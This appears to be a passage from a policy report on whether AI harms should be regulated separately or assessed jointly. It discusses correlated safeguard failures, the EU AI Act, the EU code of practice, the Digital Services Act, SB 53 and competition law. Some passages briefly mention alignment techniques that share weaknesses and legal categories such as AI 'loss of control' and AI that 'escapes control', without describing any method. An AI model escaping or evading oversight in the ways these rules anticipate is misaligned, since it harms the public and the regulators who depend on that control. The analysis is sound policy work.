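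| Replace one with a safeguard that the party can't influence and that fails 10% of the time | 0.28% |

Replacing the domestic newspaper with a foreign one could therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth safeguard, even if the foreign paper misses twice as many forgeries. A fourth safeguard would cut the risk by 90% if the safeguards failed independently, but here it only halves the risk.

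*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. They recommend prioritizing techniques with different weaknesses, often even if those techniques fail more.

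One of the weaknesses they describe applies to governments too, although they did not study laws. Safety measures can lower performance or slow development, and people may refuse to accept that. A government that fears falling behind its rivals might relax its rules on privacy, competition and elections in the same year. This is a stronger reason for joint assessment than the limited evidence that the harms interact, because testing the safeguards one at a time could not reveal the risk of their being relaxed together.

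### The argument for separate rules

A company can plan to obey a rule against using personal data without consent, and a court can decide whether the company broke it. A duty not to contribute to a harmful combination would be much less clear, because it would depend on what other companies and governments do. The company might not know about those actions and couldn't control them.

Separate rules can also have measurable targets. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American standard that a failure preventing an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Discrimination and other rights harms are much harder to express this way, so regulating them separately doesn't automatically make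 them measurable.

Separate limits also prevent a company from justifying an increase in one harm by reducing another. Some engineers accept an increased risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. In a joint assessment, an AI developer might similarly argue that better protection against cyberattacks compensates for more discrimination, even though that protection would do little for the people discriminated against. A joint assessment could keep a minimum standard for each right, but it would then add to the separate rules instead of replacing them.

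Existing regulators have expertise, legal powers and past decisions to draw on, while a new joint body would have to recruit scarce experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's code of practice for AI models, with a statement from the experts who led its drafting in 2025. They recommended expanding the EU's AI safety unit to 100 staff and changing its recruitment rules so it could compete for technical specialists.

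The economist Herbert Simon gave a more theoretical reason for studying parts separately in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example was an insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but temperature differences between rooms take days to even out. Someone studying one room for an hour can ignore the others, and someone studying it for a week needs to know only their average temperatures. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable" because the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts.

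Whether AI harms are like this depends on how strongly they are linked. If each link in a loop of three harms passes on 20% of the harm it receives, the loop adds less than 1% to the original harm, and regulators can safely ignore it. At 50% it adds 14%, and at 90% it more than triples the total. Nobody knows which figure is closest. Simon's example also suggests a compromise in which separate regulators handle everyday decisions and jointly look for slower effects every few years.

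Joint responsibility may also lead each agency to leave the work to the others. Suppose an agency with sole responsibility investigates 60% of complaints. If three agencies share the task and each independently chooses 20% to investigate, together they cover about 49%. Sharing would be an improvement only if each agency investigated more than about 26%.

Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse. The experts in their survey assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so many organisations could still blame one another. On a smaller scale, the drafters of the EU code reported that staff at the EU's AI Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest developments in AI and work out what they meant for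 the office. A government that wanted joint assessment could reduce this danger by making one named body responsible for the assessment.

Separate rules can leave gaps between regulators. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies may describe their products in ways that put them in a category with lighter duties, and that general-purpose AI doesn't fit easily into one category.

### How existing rules treat combinations

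| Rules | What each assessment covers | Treatment of combinations | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | One AI system in a particular use | Considers several rights together | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of the most capable models | Analyses each risk and then judges the total | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are enforceable |
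| EU Digital Services Act | One very large platform or search engine | Covers rights, elections and illegal content in the same assessment | In force |
| Council of Europe convention and its HUDERIA method | One AI system | Considers rights, democracy and the rule of law together | The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and the method is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from a developer's most advanced models | Counts only harm from a single incident | In force since January 2026 |

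The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classifies as high-risk, including many in policing, hiring, education, migration and the courts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, most of the law's general rules became enforceable in August 2026. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the original law regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they merely bought time.

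The delay weakens the claim that separate rules are simpler, since each high-risk use needs detailed requirements, which have taken years to write. It also shows that safeguards can share a weakness, because a single amendment postponed protections for job applicants, students, migrants and criminal suspects at the same time.

Once the high-risk rules apply, some organisations, such as public bodies, will have to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission is seeking comments until January 2027 on a draft template for this assessment. Organisations will have to send the results to a supervisory authority. If fifty agencies adopted the same model, each could file a satisfactory assessment without considering that one flaw would affect all fifty. The authority could look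 for this shared dependence because it would receive all the results.

The code of practice applies to the few developers with the most advanced models. They must identify and analyse each serious risk from a model, then decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developers must add safeguards and repeat the process. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't specify how to combine the individual risks. When the code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the process far more demanding than normal industry practice.

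This process has fewer independent layers than it seems to, because the same company carries out every step. In a November 2026 open letter, campaigners and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and argued that the EU should build the capacity to check them. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies changed their practices afterwards. The Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with that law. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for these models.

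The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring that platforms assess the harms in this report together. At least once a year, a very large platform must examine whether it contributes to illegal content, violations of fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and threats to health and children. It must consider how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and content moderation affect these risks, and how its remedies could affect people's rights. X did not mention Grok in its risk reports, which shows that a company writing its own assessment can leave out something important even when its duty is broad. The law also covers each platform separately, although a disinformation campaign usually spreads across several.

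In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened for signature an AI convention covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), written in preparation for the convention, proposed a "coherent and integrated" method for assessing harms to all three. A project team would first look for warning signs in how and where it plans to use an AI system. It would then consult the people affected, assess the possible harms with them, plan how to reduce those harms, and collect evidence that the plan had worked. In 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted a shorter version, called HUDERIA, as voluntary guidance.

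Leslie and colleagues translated damage to democracy into effects on particular rights. This makes the damage easier to assess but may leave some of it out. A country that depends on one company's model has lost political independence even if nobody can yet identify a violated right. The method also assesses one project at a time, so it is better at finding several harms from one system than interactions between systems.

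SB 53 is the clearest example of regulating these harms separately. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises developers' main duties under SB 53, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 15 days. Developers can tell fairly easily whether these duties apply, but the definition leaves out most disinformation and rights harms, and any catastrophe that builds up through many small events.

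Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and an American framework for managing AI risk mostly address individual harms and particular uses. All three offer limited help with aggregate effects, such as the flood of AI-written comments described earlier, which an assessment of the writing tool alone could miss. That supports assessing the harms together, but it doesn't require a large new system. A legislature could require agencies to measure what share of their mail they read and to report when it falls.

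### Whether attention to catastrophes distracts from present harms

Some critics fear that listing present harms alongside possible catastrophes would draw all the attention to the catastrophes. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both and about the connections between them.

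Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI, some warning of catastrophe and others describing immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. Participants in general remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophes.

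These results are good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't automatically make people worry less about another. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether focusing on one danger takes funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from another. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on bioweapons can't spend the same day on discrimination, even if its members have become more worried about both.

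The AI Act's timetable is only weak evidence that concern about catastrophes displaced concern about rights. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which mainly protect people from present harms, while its powers to enforce the rules on the most capable models began in August 2026. But the official explanation is that the standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas drafters had finished the code of practice in 2025.

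*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the claim that talk of existential risk draws investment into AI and away from present problems. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would have to show that the money reduced efforts to deal with present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms.

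### Remedies that work against each other

A remedy for one harm can make another worse. For example, a law against disinformation might prevent 10 units of harm in a country with independent courts and cause 2 through mistaken censorship, for a net benefit of 8. In a country where the government controls the courts, officials might use the same law against critics without applying it to their own propaganda. There, the law might prevent only 4 units of harm and cause 12, for a net loss of 8. In both countries, the law would pass an assessment that measured only disinformation. The arrests of journalists in San Luis Potosí show that this danger is real.

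The wording of a law can reduce the conflict. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Digital Omnibus expanded restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, with the new prohibitions taking effect on December 2, 2026. To enforce such a ban, officials mainly have to establish whether the person shown agreed to the image. A law against disinformation requires them to decide what is true, which gives a dishonest government much more room for abuse.

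Identity checks for people who comment on proposed rules create a different conflict, because they could give the government a list of its critics. An independent organisation could confirm that each commenter is a real citizen without giving the agency any names. Someone concerned only with fake comments would have little reason to add this safeguard.

Competition law can also conflict with efforts to make AI safer. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief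 executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Competition law is partly meant to prevent concentrated power, and an agreement among the largest companies to delay new products could harm customers and protect those companies from rivals. But if each company fears losing customers by slowing down alone, it's possible that none will slow down, even when all of them think it would be safer. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because the companies can still compete on price and quality.

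An exemption could also be misused, because companies might use safety meetings to coordinate prices or set standards that small competitors can't afford to meet. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which discussions are safe without exempting them from the law, although private customers might still sue. The EU code leaves the same problem unresolved. It encourages developers to share methods for testing their models, but any agreement to exchange information must still comply with EU law, including its competition rules.
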